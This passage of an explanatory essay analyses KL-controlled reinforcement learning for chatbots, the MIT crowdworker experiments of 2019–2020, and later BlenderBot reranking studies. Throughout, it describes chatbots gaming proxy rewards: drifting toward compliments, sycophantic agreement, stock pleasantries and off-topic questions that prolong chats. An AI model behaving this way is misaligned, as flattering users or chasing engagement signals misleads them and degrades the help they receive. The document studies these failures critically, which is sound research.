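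The main method the group compared with KL-control was a discrete version of Batch Constrained Q-learning (DBCQ). It draws several candidate words from the prior and picks the one with the highest *Q*. The prior affects which words are drawn, but not which of them is picked. With ten candidates, a word whose prior probability is 0.01 is drawn about 10 percent of the time. If the network overrates that word enough, the bot picks it every time it is drawn, and so uses it almost ten times as often as the prior would.

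Jaques and colleagues gave DBCQ the same prior and the same dropout estimate. They blamed its poor results on the underlying Q-network, which drifted away from the prior until its values for ordinary language were unrealistic. The comparison isn't quite fair to the original method, which also adjusts each candidate action slightly. DBCQ omits that step because it makes no sense for words, but they acknowledged that it may be critical to good performance.

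Way Off-Policy learning did best on the pole-balancing task, beating ordinary Q-learning, DBCQ, simple imitation and the program that generated the logged data. The reward in that task was correct, so the result is good evidence that the method reduces extrapolation error, but no evidence about how it performs when the reward is wrong.

### The bot that KL-control aims for

The effect on a wrong reward is easier to calculate if the bot chooses a whole reply *y* at once and later rewards don't matter. Training then looks for the probabilities π(*y*) that maximize

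Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*)/*c* − Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/*p*(*y*)),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero gives

*r*(*y*)/*c* − log(π(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) − 1 + λ = 0.

So log π(*y*) equals log *p*(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/*c* plus a constant, and

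π(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*c*) / *Z*,

where *Z* = Σ *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*c*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) has a shorter proof. For any policy, the objective equals log *Z* minus the KL divergence from that policy to this solution, so it is highest when the divergence is zero. KL-control is therefore a kind of imitation, in which the model to imitate is the prior with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

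Suppose the bot can give a substantive reply, ask a question or pay a compliment. The prior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. With *c* = 2, the three weights are

0.6 × e^0.1 = 0.663, 0.3 × e^0.25 = 0.385, 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.165.

They add up to 1.213, and dividing each by this total gives shares of about 55, 32 and 14 percent. The table also shows what happens under weaker penalties. Its last column assumes that the replies are really worth 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 to the user, values the training program isn't given.

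| | Substantive reply | Question | Compliment | Average reward | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| *c* = 2 | 55% | 32% | 14% | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| *c* = 0.5 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| *c* = 0.1 | 0.2% | 2% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The reward rises from row to row as the value to the user falls. A strong penalty slows the decline in value, but no setting of *c* makes this bot better than the prior, because the reward ranks the three replies in the wrong order.

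KL-control does keep out nonsense. If the example also included a garbled sentence with a prior probability of one in a trillion and the full reward of 1.0, the bot would produce it only about once in a hundred billion replies, even with *c* = 0.1. KL-control doesn't keep out compliments, because they are ordinary English that the prior already used. This is consistent with Jaques and colleagues' 2019 results, in which KL-controlled bots kept to realistic language but became more polite and cheerful.

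How strong a given *c* is depends on the scale of the reward. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, writes the solution as a ratio between two outputs:

π(*y*₁)/π(*y*₂) = (*p*(*y*₁)/*p*(*y*₂)) × exp((*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))/*c*).

Under the 2019 weights, a 60-word answer from the user earns a reward of about 8.9. With *c* = 2, a reply that reliably draws such an answer can have its odds relative to a reply that draws nothing multiplied by about 84, unless the program rescales the rewards first. Under the same penalty, the full question reward of 0.157 raises a reply's relative odds by only 8 percent.

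The MIT papers also leave the setting of *c* unclear. They list *c* as the weight on the reward, but their formula divides the reward by *c*. If the program multiplied the reward by 2 instead of dividing it by 2, the row for *c* = 0.5 would apply, and compliments would triple.

### When a little optimization helps

Research from the past two years gives a more exact account of when this reweighting does harm. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a bot does something equals

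Cov(*g*, exp(*r*/*c*)) / *Z*,

where *g* is 1 for replies that show the behavior and 0 for the rest, and the covariance is taken over the prior's replies. For compliments in the example with *c* = 2, this is 0.0436/1.213, or 3.6 percentage points, which matches the rise from 10 to 13.6 percent. When the penalty is strong, the change is roughly Cov(*g*, *r*)/*c*. A behavior therefore becomes more common if the prior's replies that show it earn more reward, on average, than its other replies.

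The same approximation works with the reply's true value in place of *g*. In the example, the covariance between reward and value is −0.08, so even light training makes the bot worse. If the covariance were positive, light training would help, but stronger training could still undo the gain by favoring replies with high reward but low value.

*Correlated Proxies* builds a similar condition into its definition of a proxy, as a positive correlation ρ under some base policy. It counts a policy as reward hacking if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. It then proves a lower bound on the improvement:

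gain in true reward/σ₁ ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy/σ₂ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² is another measure of distance from that policy. If the bracket is positive, the bot has really improved. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) concludes that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. The factor √(1 − ρ²) rises from 0.44 when ρ is 0.9 to 0.95 when ρ is 0.3. But a developer needs ρ to use the bound, and nobody can calculate it for laughter or message length without separate evidence about what users valued.

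The proof uses χ² instead of KL because χ² rises much faster when a policy takes actions that the base policy rarely took. In an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Adding a KL penalty therefore improved the result by 7.65, and switching to χ² added only another 0.13.

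A penalty on individual actions can also miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, *Correlated Proxies* found that a policy could stay close to the original doses at each step and still push blood glucose far outside the healthy range. It recommends penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its actions. The two penalties are equivalent for RLHF on single answers, but may not be for long conversations. A bot that is slightly more likely to change the subject whenever a user says goodbye could stay close to the prior on each turn and still keep people talking for much longer.

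### Rare replies with very high rewards

Comparing averages can mislead when a few replies earn far more than the rest. Suppose substantive replies always earn 0.3, while flattery earns 2.0 one time in 20 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.1. With a strong penalty (*c* = 2), training makes flattery less common, because its average weight is 1.09 against 1.16 for substance. With a weak penalty (*c* = 0.25), flattery becomes more common, because its average weight is 150 against 3.3. Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample of the same kind. A trial with a strong penalty can therefore show flattery declining even though a run with a weaker penalty would spread it.

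*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true value plus error and shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often the error is enormous. If extreme errors are rare enough (a "light" tail) and the error is independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty can keep improving the bot. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward by very occasionally producing a hugely overrated output, while staying arbitrarily close to the prior in KL divergence and being no more useful than before.

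Most of the reward signals used for chatbots, such as yes-or-no labels and sentiment scores, have an upper limit, so they avoid this extreme failure. Conversation length has no such limit, and its distribution in Chai's data had a very heavy tail. But that doesn't by itself mean the theorem applies, because the theorem is about differences in average reward between replies. Someone who chats for 5,000 messages whatever the bot says adds to the tail of conversation lengths without making any reply an outlier.

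The favorable half of the result is harder to apply to chat, because the error is probably not independent of the value. A short reply that is mostly praise has less room for help. Kwa and colleagues also think independence does not hold in practice, although the two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

### Why a penalized bot can still repeat itself

Jaques and colleagues expected the −log π term to preserve variety, but their KL-controlled bots were still more repetitive than the prior. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this kind of narrowing can happen even when the algorithm works correctly. Differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so when the penalty is weak, the optimal solution itself puts nearly all the probability on one kind of reply, as with the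 bot that gives compliments 98 percent of the time.

The direction of the KL penalty contributes to the problem. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of training for reasoning tasks, points out that KL(π‖*p*) penalizes a model for producing replies that are unlikely under the prior but not for dropping good options. If a bot always gives the same reply, the divergence is log(1/*p*), where *p* is that reply's prior probability. This is 2.3 for a compliment with a prior probability of 0.1 and 13.8 for a remark with a probability of one in a million, so repeating a stock pleasantry incurs one of the smallest penalties.

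*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that KL penalties prevent collapse, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. But its proof shows only that every reply possible under the prior keeps a probability above zero. In the example, substantive replies keep only 0.2 percent of the probability, so a user would probably never see one.

The MIT bots' repetition therefore has at least two possible explanations. The data may have been too narrow, or the objective itself may have favored a few replies. A larger log would reduce the repetition only in the first case. The five-utterance memory may have made the repetition worse, since a pleasantry the bot had used six utterances earlier was no longer in the input to either the policy or the prior.

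### The cost of staying close, and repairing the reward

A stronger penalty isn't always safer, because it also preserves the prior's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training in which some rewarded answers were correct and others were hacks. In one setting, training without a penalty made hacks less common. A strong KL penalty removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty helps only if the prior's mix of answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. For a chatbot, the quality of the original conversation data therefore matters, and movie scripts and Reddit threads are not obviously good examples of how to comfort someone.

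Some developers of reasoning models now train without the KL penalty. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a proxy reward can do but doesn't correct the reward itself. They prefer to correct the reward, which makes more sense when developers know what is wrong with it. Otherwise, limiting the damage may be the best they can do.

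Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction for one known fault, agreement with a user's false belief. They subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to keep agreement at its original rate. Applied to the compliments in the example, the same calculation gives

*c* × log(average weight of compliments/average weight of other replies) = 2 × log(1.649/1.165) ≈ 0.69.

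Lowering the compliment's reward from 1.0 to about 0.31 would keep compliments at 10 percent.

They also measured how often such a correction might be needed. For each of a set of prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When they generated several new replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher on average and less common on the others. These reward models were trained on preference ratings, so the percentages don't apply to rewards based on laughter or conversation length.

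The correction needs a program that can recognize unwarranted agreement, and for compliments it would need one that can tell flattery from deserved praise. Shapira and colleagues warn that any such program will make mistakes, and that training a model against it may teach the model to exploit those mistakes.

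## The MIT experiments with crowdworkers, 2019–2020

A KL penalty keeps a bot's language close to the original model's, but no one can predict from the mathematics whether people will enjoy talking to the bot. The MIT group tested this with crowdworkers in 2019 and again in 2020, when it had a larger log of conversations to train on. In the 2020 study, bots trained with KL-control drew more positive reactions than the language model they started from, but the crowdworkers rated them lower.

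### The bots and the testers

To collect conversations to learn from, the group first trained more than 40 chatbots on movie dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, put them on a website and logged what people typed to them. When Jaques and colleagues ran their first study, the log held 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's response. It held 46,061 for the second study, which they presented at a conference on language processing in November 2020.

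The bots were small recurrent networks, which read and write one word at a time while keeping a running summary of the conversation. The 2020 prior had 76.6 million parameters and could write sentences of at most 30 words and punctuation marks. The 2019 prior had 95.4 million parameters because the group had added layers to track the emotion and meaning of each message. Reward training took about half an hour per bot on one graphics card.

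The untrained bots performed poorly. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, collected 565 ratings of twelve of them on the same website. The bots' average quality ratings ranged from 2.0 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, and one bot answered "no" to a user who wrote about feeling sad.

The group recruited 90 people in 2019 and 80 in 2020 to test the trained bots through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Testers had to chat with each bot for at least three turns in the first study and six in the second, where each person tried seven or eight bots. After each chat, they rated the bot from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether its replies fitted the conversation) and empathy, giving a total between 5 and 35. Each bot's average came from about 45 ratings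 in the first study and about 40 in the second. Testers could also vote individual replies up or down during the chat.

A bot has little time to repeat itself in three turns, so the longer minimum made the second study a harder test of variety. But six turns are still too few to show whether someone would tire of the bot within a week.

### Which signals matched the votes

Before training the 2020 bots, Jaques and colleagues checked 30 candidate signals against the votes in the log. They compared each signal's average for upvoted replies with its averages for downvoted replies and replies without votes. The user's sentiment and laughter were higher for upvoted replies, as were the bot's own sentiment and laughter, its similarity to the user's message and its avoidance of repetition. Conversation length and specificity (the use of less common words) were not higher for upvoted replies.

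The group didn't follow this test strictly when it built the final reward. The reward includes question-asking, which isn't on the appendix's list of signals that tracked votes, and it omits the bot's own laughter, which is on the list.

The result for conversation length is little evidence of whether people stay longer with a bot they like. Many of the people on the website were paid workers who had to reach a minimum number of turns, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that chats averaged only 5.43 turns when three were required. If the group used its usual discount of 0.5, the length reward also depended mostly on how close a reply was to the end of the chat.

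The evidence for user sentiment was better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 highest-rated conversations with the 100 lowest-rated and found that users wrote more, and more positively, in the highest-rated ones. Many users left soon after writing something negative. Sentiment also correlated more closely with ratings than the standard automatic measures of dialogue quality did.

For bots not yet trained on users' reactions, a cheerful user was a reasonable sign of a good conversation. The same paper warned against making sentiment or similarity a target. In the bots' conversations with themselves, extreme similarity of mood or meaning was associated with less varied replies, as were constant questions.

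### More positive reactions, lower ratings

The 2020 study compared the untrained prior with five bots trained on the full combination of rewards. Two used KL-control, one with ordinary Q-learning and one with Ψ-learning. A third used DBCQ. The other two used Q-learning without a KL penalty, one with dropout and one without. The paper calls the version without dropout Batch Q.

The margins in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals. The last two columns are in standard deviations above or below average. "User reactions" is the group's summary of how positively people responded.

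| Bot (2020) | Total | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Empathy | Votes | User reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained prior | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.08 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control, Q-learning | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control, Ψ-learning | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| DBCQ | 10.17 ± 1.29 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 2.10 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
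| Batch Q with dropout | 9.38 ± 1.31 | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 2.58 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Batch Q | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 2.18 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

KL-control worked as a way of training on a fixed log. Jaques and colleagues found that the two KL-control bots together had significantly higher totals than the other three trained bots (p < .005). The evidence for dropout is weaker. They credit dropout with a modest improvement in fluency, but in these ratings Batch Q's fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15 when they added it.

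The comparison with the prior matters more for judging the reward. The Ψ-learning bot drew the most positive reactions of any bot in the table, but its total rating was 4.73 points below the prior's. Testers also gave it fewer upvotes than the prior, so the result doesn't depend on the final rating form alone.

The size of the gain in reactions is uncertain because the paper gives no margins for it. Batch Q is another reason for caution, because people reacted to it slightly more positively than to the prior even though its total score was not far above the minimum of 5.

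Testers rated the Q-learning version of KL-control 3.85 points lower in total than the prior. Diversity accounts for the largest part of that gap (1.40), followed by fluency (0.95) and empathy (0.80). The quality rating differed by only 0.42, which is within the margin of error. Testers clearly found the trained bot more monotonous and less fluent, but the evidence that they thought it worse overall comes mainly from adding up the scales.

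High diversity isn't always good, either. DBCQ had the highest diversity of any trained bot but by far the lowest fluency, and Jaques and colleagues describe its variety as randomness.

The 2019 study had the same problem. Jaques and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that training had not improved quality ratings over the prior. The prior's total rating, which appears in the appendix of the 2020 paper, was 18.59, compared with 14.67 for KL-control with Ψ-learning and 13.98 for KL-control with Q-learning. Diversity fell from 4.66 to 2.82 and 3.42, respectively. Reactions barely changed, from −0.05 for the prior to 0.03 and 0.01, so the evidence that KL-control draws more positive reactions comes mostly from the second study.

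The group also counted repeated words. All the reward-trained bots repeated themselves more than the prior, both within replies and across conversations, even though 30 percent of the 2020 reward by weight was for avoiding repetition. The log more than tripled between the studies, but the gap between the prior and the best KL-control bot hardly changed, from 3.92 points to 3.85. This is only a rough test of whether the log's small size was the problem, as Jaques and colleagues suspected, since the group also changed the prior, the reward and the minimum length of the chats.

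### Questions, good wishes and support

Jaques and colleagues printed two short conversations that both began with a user asking what was up. Batch Q responded by asking where the user had got something, called it exciting, asked about work and continued until the reply broke off. When the user agreed to talk, it asked "where did you say to me?" and told the user several times how good they were. The researchers report that Batch Q asked only questions and used the maximum number of words in every sentence.

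They attribute both the questions and the long replies to exploitation of the question reward. That explains the questions but not the length, since no part of the combined reward is higher for long replies. Extrapolation error is a more likely cause of the length.

The KL-control bot answered the same greeting in good English. Its reply said it hoped the user would have a great day and wished them the best, and the user responded, "oh thank you that's very sweet of you." The bot then said it was excited to meet new people. It never answered the question of what was up, and its good wishes were better suited to the end of a chat. But the user thanked and complimented it, which would count as a success on a sentiment score.

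After seeing many replies of this kind, the group wrote four lists of phrases to measure the change. A program checked whether each of a bot's replies contained a phrase from a list:

- **Compliments** included "you are beautiful", "you're the best" and "i like you".
- **Polite phrases** included "please", "thanks", "I'm sorry" and "have a great day".
- **Supportive phrases** included "you're not alone", "it will get better", "you're right" and "I'm in the same boat".
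- **Cheerful phrases** included "happy", "excited", "glad", "great" and "the best".

The KL-control bot's first reply counts as both polite and cheerful, because "have a great day" is on the politeness list and "great" and "the best" are on the cheerfulness list. Its second reply counts as cheerful because it contains "excited".

The lists are crude. "I'm not happy" would count as cheerful, and comforting someone who had only said hello would count the same as comforting someone who needed it. Because the researchers wrote the lists after noticing the behavior, the counts can show how common it was but can't reveal changes the researchers hadn't noticed. The supportive list also mixes sympathy with agreement, so a bot that says "you're right" to everyone, which researchers would now call sycophantic, would score well on it.

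The Reddit-trained bots already used some of these phrases, so reward training only had to make them more frequent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues published samples in which bots without reward training wrote "i am in the same boat" and told a user they were sorry about a rough day.

The bots trained on laughter became supportive rather than funny. Jaques and colleagues found in 2019 that the laughter bot was the most supportive of the single-reward bots, and in 2020 they again described bots trained this way as extremely supportive and cheerful. This is probably because people write "haha" to be friendly as well as when something is funny, and a small language model can produce a kind remark far more easily than a joke. In 2019, testers gave the laughter bot the second-highest empathy rating among the single-reward bots (3.20), but also the lowest diversity rating (2.33) and the fewest upvotes.

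Jaques and colleagues reported that the bot trained in 2019 on the number of words in users' messages failed to make people write more. How much people write to a stranger's chatbot probably depends more on the person, and on how much the task pays, than on anything these bots could say.

In a further comparison in 2020, the group trained a KL-control bot only on the sentiment of its own replies. It wrote more positively than the prior, and its users wrote more positively too. People tend to match the tone of whoever addresses them, so the result suggests that a bot rewarded for its users' sentiment can raise its score by being relentlessly upbeat, without learning anything about what they want.

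### One reward at a time

Both studies also trained bots on single rewards, all with KL-control and Ψ-learning. A dash means the group reported no bot trained on that reward that year.

| Reward | 2019 total | 2020 total | 2020 diversity | 2020 user reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained prior | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| User's sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 | 2.90 | 0.05 |
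| User's laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 | 3.05 | 0.01 |
| Votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 | 2.88 | −0.07 |
| Question | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 | 2.63 | 0.09 |
| Similarity of meaning | 12.43 ± 1.75 | 12.85 ± 1.77 | 2.38 | −0.11 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 ± 1.44 | – | – | – |
| Sentiment transition | 13.60 ± 1.63 | – | – | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 ± 1.84 | – | – | – |
| Word overlap | – | 14.60 ± 2.00 | 2.98 | −0.18 |
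| Low repetition | – | 15.48 ± 1.97 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| Bot's sentiment | – | 12.05 ± 1.91 | 1.88 | 0.14 |

User sentiment produced the highest total in 2019, and low repetition the highest in 2020. The low-repetition reward depends only on the bot's own words, so the most successful reward in the second study didn't use human reactions. It also didn't fully fix the repetition it targeted. Testers rated the resulting bot's diversity at 2.95, well below the prior's 4.05, perhaps because a bot can avoid reusing words within a chat and still keep to a narrow range of subjects. The bot had the highest ratings of the eight for fluency and empathy. Jaques and colleagues don't explain why avoiding repeated words should make a bot seem more empathetic.

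The bot trained on its own sentiment had the lowest total rating, 12.05, and a diversity rating of only 1.88, yet it drew the most positive reactions of the eight. The word-overlap bot had the second-highest total and drew the least positive reactions. Across all eight bots, the correlation between total rating and user reactions is about −0.2, which is too weak to mean anything with so few bots. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear positive relation in conversations with untrained bots. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because theirs compares conversations and this one compares averages for whole bots. But the difference is what we would expect if the connection between pleasant reactions and good conversation weakened once bots were trained to produce those reactions.

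Most of the ranking could be chance. If two averages have margins of *a* and *b*, the margin on their difference is roughly √(*a*² + *b*²). For low repetition and user sentiment in 2020, that is √(1.97² + 2.25²), or about 3.0, and their totals differ by only 1.08. Even the highest and lowest totals, 15.48 and 12.05, have overlapping intervals. Their difference of 3.43 exceeds its margin of about 2.7, but eight bots make 28 pairs, and the largest difference among them will often exceed its margin by chance. The formula also requires independent ratings, but each tester rated several bots, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found that some people gave significantly higher scores than others.

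The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Each row reports a single trained bot, and a second run on the same reward might have produced a noticeably different one. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues saved each bot at three points in its training, chatted with all three versions and gave testers the one they liked best. A different choice could have changed the order of the middle rows.

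That selection gave the trained bots an advantage, and they still scored below the prior, which makes the comparison more convincing. In 2019 every bot trained on a single reward scored below the prior by more than the margin of error. In 2020 all eight again scored lower, but the difference was clear only for the bots trained on similarity of meaning and on their own sentiment. The low-repetition bot was only 0.55 points behind, so it may have been as good as the prior. No combination of method and reward in either study produced a bot with a higher total rating than the prior.

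Combining rewards didn't reliably help. In 2019 the Ψ-learning bot trained on the full combination scored 14.67, higher than all but two of the single-reward bots. In 2020 its counterpart scored 11.30, lower than all eight single-reward bots. One possible explanation, which the group didn't test, is that the 2020 rewards reinforced one another. A stock pleasantry could earn several of them at once by being positive in tone and drawing a friendly answer.

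### Whether reactions beat votes

The best-known claim from this work is that a bot learns more from how people react than from the votes they cast. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Social and Affective Machine Learning*, Jaques (2019) concluded that implicit, affective signals were more effective than asking people to label their preferences. According to the caption of the 2020 paper's table of single rewards, implicit signals outperformed votes. Jaques later said on the podcast Talk RL that optimizing for the implicit signals, though they were imperfect proxies, had still worked better than optimizing for thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

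The first study offers some support, since the sentiment bot's total was 2.40 points higher than the vote bot's, slightly more than the margin of 2.2. But sentiment was the best of seven alternatives to votes, and choosing the winner after seeing the results exaggerates its lead. The laughter bot did no better than the vote bot, scoring 12.98 against 13.00.

The second study, with three times as many logged exchanges, didn't replicate the result. The bot trained on votes had a higher total (14.53) than the bots trained on users' sentiment (14.40) and laughter (14.28), though these differences are far too small to matter. The only bots with higher totals were those trained for word overlap and low repetition, neither of which measures users' reactions.

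Jaques and colleagues base their 2020 claim partly on the separate quality rating, where the sentiment bot scored highest, at 2.60. The vote bot scored 2.53, and the margin of error on the difference is about 0.7. Judging by the total ratings, votes and reactions seem to have done about equally well.

In 2020, the bot trained on votes scored 3.23 points higher in total than the bot trained by the same method on all the other signals combined, with a margin of error of about 2.6. This counts against the claim as Jaques made it in the interview, where she stressed that the group had used many signals and not just sentiment.

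One result supports the group's explanation of why votes are hard to learn from. Training on votes should at least have earned the bot more upvotes, but in 2020 six of the other seven single-reward bots received more upvotes than it did. Jaques and colleagues argue that people voted too rarely to provide a useful signal, even though the researchers had encouraged them to vote. That is plausible, but it concerns the number of votes, not how informative each one is. Neither study compared equal numbers of votes and reactions, or tested whether a few thousand more votes would have changed the result.

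The comparison between votes and the implicit reward was also not fully independent, because the group had used votes to decide which of its 30 signals belonged in the 2020 reward. Without the votes, it would have had less reason to drop conversation length, for example. A developer who collected no explicit feedback couldn't have chosen the signals in the same way.

### The group's own account

Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that their rewards had not been enough to raise ratings, at least with the data they could collect, and wrote that the question of what to optimize "remains open." They doubted that their rewards covered everything that makes a conversation good, and proposed looking for ones that depend on many turns. They noted that all their annotations came from online workers in the United States, and called for a more representative group before anyone used the method in a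 real product.

Jaques told Talk RL that the team had found it very difficult to optimize discounted rewards spread over a whole conversation, such as its length. Jaques also described the trained bots as overly positive, polite and cheerful, and said they had probably overfitted to a very small set of conversations. When the interviewer pointed out that a person might want help writing something frightening, Jaques agreed that sentiment was an imperfect signal, but still expected feedback from ordinary use to be easier to scale than ratings.

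In the 2020 paper, the researchers also defended the politeness, arguing that for many practical uses a developer may need a bot to be appropriate, positive and polite even if some users think less of its conversation. That aim is reasonable for a company worried about offensive replies, and the experiments show that reward training can move a bot toward it. But the group began with a different aim, which was to learn from people's reactions what they enjoy.

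## The same system trained on different signals

The MIT group trained a separate small network for each individual reward, and most of the differences between the resulting bots could have been due to chance. Two later studies isolate the effect of the signal better. Pang and colleagues left one chatbot unchanged and varied only the program that chose among its candidate replies. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, gave a robot in a Japanese shopping mall six ways of speaking and varied only what counted as a success.

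### One chatbot, six signals

Pang and colleagues used a log of 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot had sent to members of the public between August 2022 and January 2023 to train a classifier for each signal. They then used reranking, also called best-of-N, which Chai uses too. A three-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest classifier score. A control version sent the candidate to which BlenderBot had assigned the highest probability, which requires no information about users.

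Crowdworkers read a conversation and two possible next replies, one from ordinary BlenderBot and one from a reranked version, then chose the better reply or called a tie. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, so a rude reply would tend to lose even if it would have kept a user talking.

The researchers had first tried GPT-3.5 as the judge, but it matched their own choices on only 64.5 percent of pairs, compared with 86 percent for the crowdworkers. The researchers did use GPT-3.5 to label the behavior in each reply, and its labels agreed with theirs more than 90 percent of the time.

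The win rate in the table is the percentage of pairs the reranked reply won minus the percentage it lost. The margins are approximate 95 percent intervals based on the published wins and losses.

| Version | Pairs judged | Win rate | Seeks information | Seeks information off topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | – | 32.5% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
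| Control: most probable candidate | 100 | +3.0 ± 15 | 43.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User replied | 100 | −1.0 ± 16 | 47.5% | 5.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | 200 | +12.0 ± 12 | 46.0% | 4.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | 100 | +5.0 ± 16 | 56.0% | 8.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive or neutral, at least 5 words | 200 | +8.5 ± 11 | 60.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | 200 | +6.5 ± 12 | 41.0% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
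| Joy, at least 5 words | 200 | +9.5 ± 11 | 49.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

With five of the six signals, people preferred the system's replies to ordinary BlenderBot's, whereas no MIT bot had a higher total rating than the model it started from. Reranking probably helped, because every candidate was a reply that BlenderBot could already generate fluently.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks. Pang and colleagues report that the leads for 20-word answers and for joy are both statistically significant, but a two-sided test on the wins and losses alone gives a *p*-value just under 0.05 for the 20-word signal and about 0.09 for joy. The researchers also collected a second batch of 100 judgments only for signals that had done well in the first, which tends to exaggerate those signals' leads. The "replied" signal got only 100 judgments, and its margin of error is wide enough to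 include a 12-point lead.

The control is the fairer comparison, since it also picks one reply from several. Crowdworkers preferred the 20-word version to the control by 7.5 points and the joy version by 4.0. Both leads are within a margin of error of about 11 points, so the study doesn't establish that predicting users' reactions works better than choosing BlenderBot's most probable reply.

Pang and colleagues also recalculated the results after excluding reranked replies that were off topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. The reranked versions' lead over ordinary BlenderBot then grew to 15.9 points for 20-word answers and 16.8 for joy. They suggest combining such signals with safeguards. But the recalculation kept ordinary BlenderBot's bad replies, so the reranked version would probably have gained even if the two had been equally good.

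### More questions, and more or less controversy

According to the appendix, the behavior labels are based on a sample of 200 replies per version. At that sample size, a change from ordinary BlenderBot is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds roughly 9 or 10 percentage points for information-seeking, 6 to 8 for controversy and 5 or 6 for unfriendliness. Six signals and six behaviors (the table omits insincere and off-topic replies) make 36 changes, and one or two of those would pass that test by luck.

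Information-seeking rose under every signal, and only the rise for positive sentiment, from 32.5 to 41.0 percent, is within the margin. Much of the increase may be unrelated to users, because the control also reached 43.0 percent. Questions like "What do you do for fun?" are stock phrases, and a language model gives stock phrases high probability. The only signals that clearly exceeded the control were messages of at least five words (56.0 percent) and positive or neutral messages of at least five words (60.0 percent). The 20-word signal may have led to fewer questions than the five-word signal because an ordinary answer to a question easily passes five words but often falls short of 20.

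Off-topic requests for information also rose, from 3.0 to 8.0 percent under three of the signals, slightly more than chance would explain. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot might ask somewhat irrelevant questions to keep people engaged. Their labeling instructions gave an example of insincerity in which a bot asks what New York is, apparently to prolong the chat. But insincere replies stayed between 19.0 and 22.5 percent under all six signals, close to ordinary BlenderBot's 20.0 percent, so the extra questions weren't generally insincere.

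Selecting for joy halved controversial replies, from 17.0 to 8.5 percent, a drop larger than the margin of 6.5 points. Selecting for any reply raised them to 24.5 percent, but that increase of 7.5 points is slightly less than its margin of 7.9. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 9.0 to 12.5 percent, is well within the margin.

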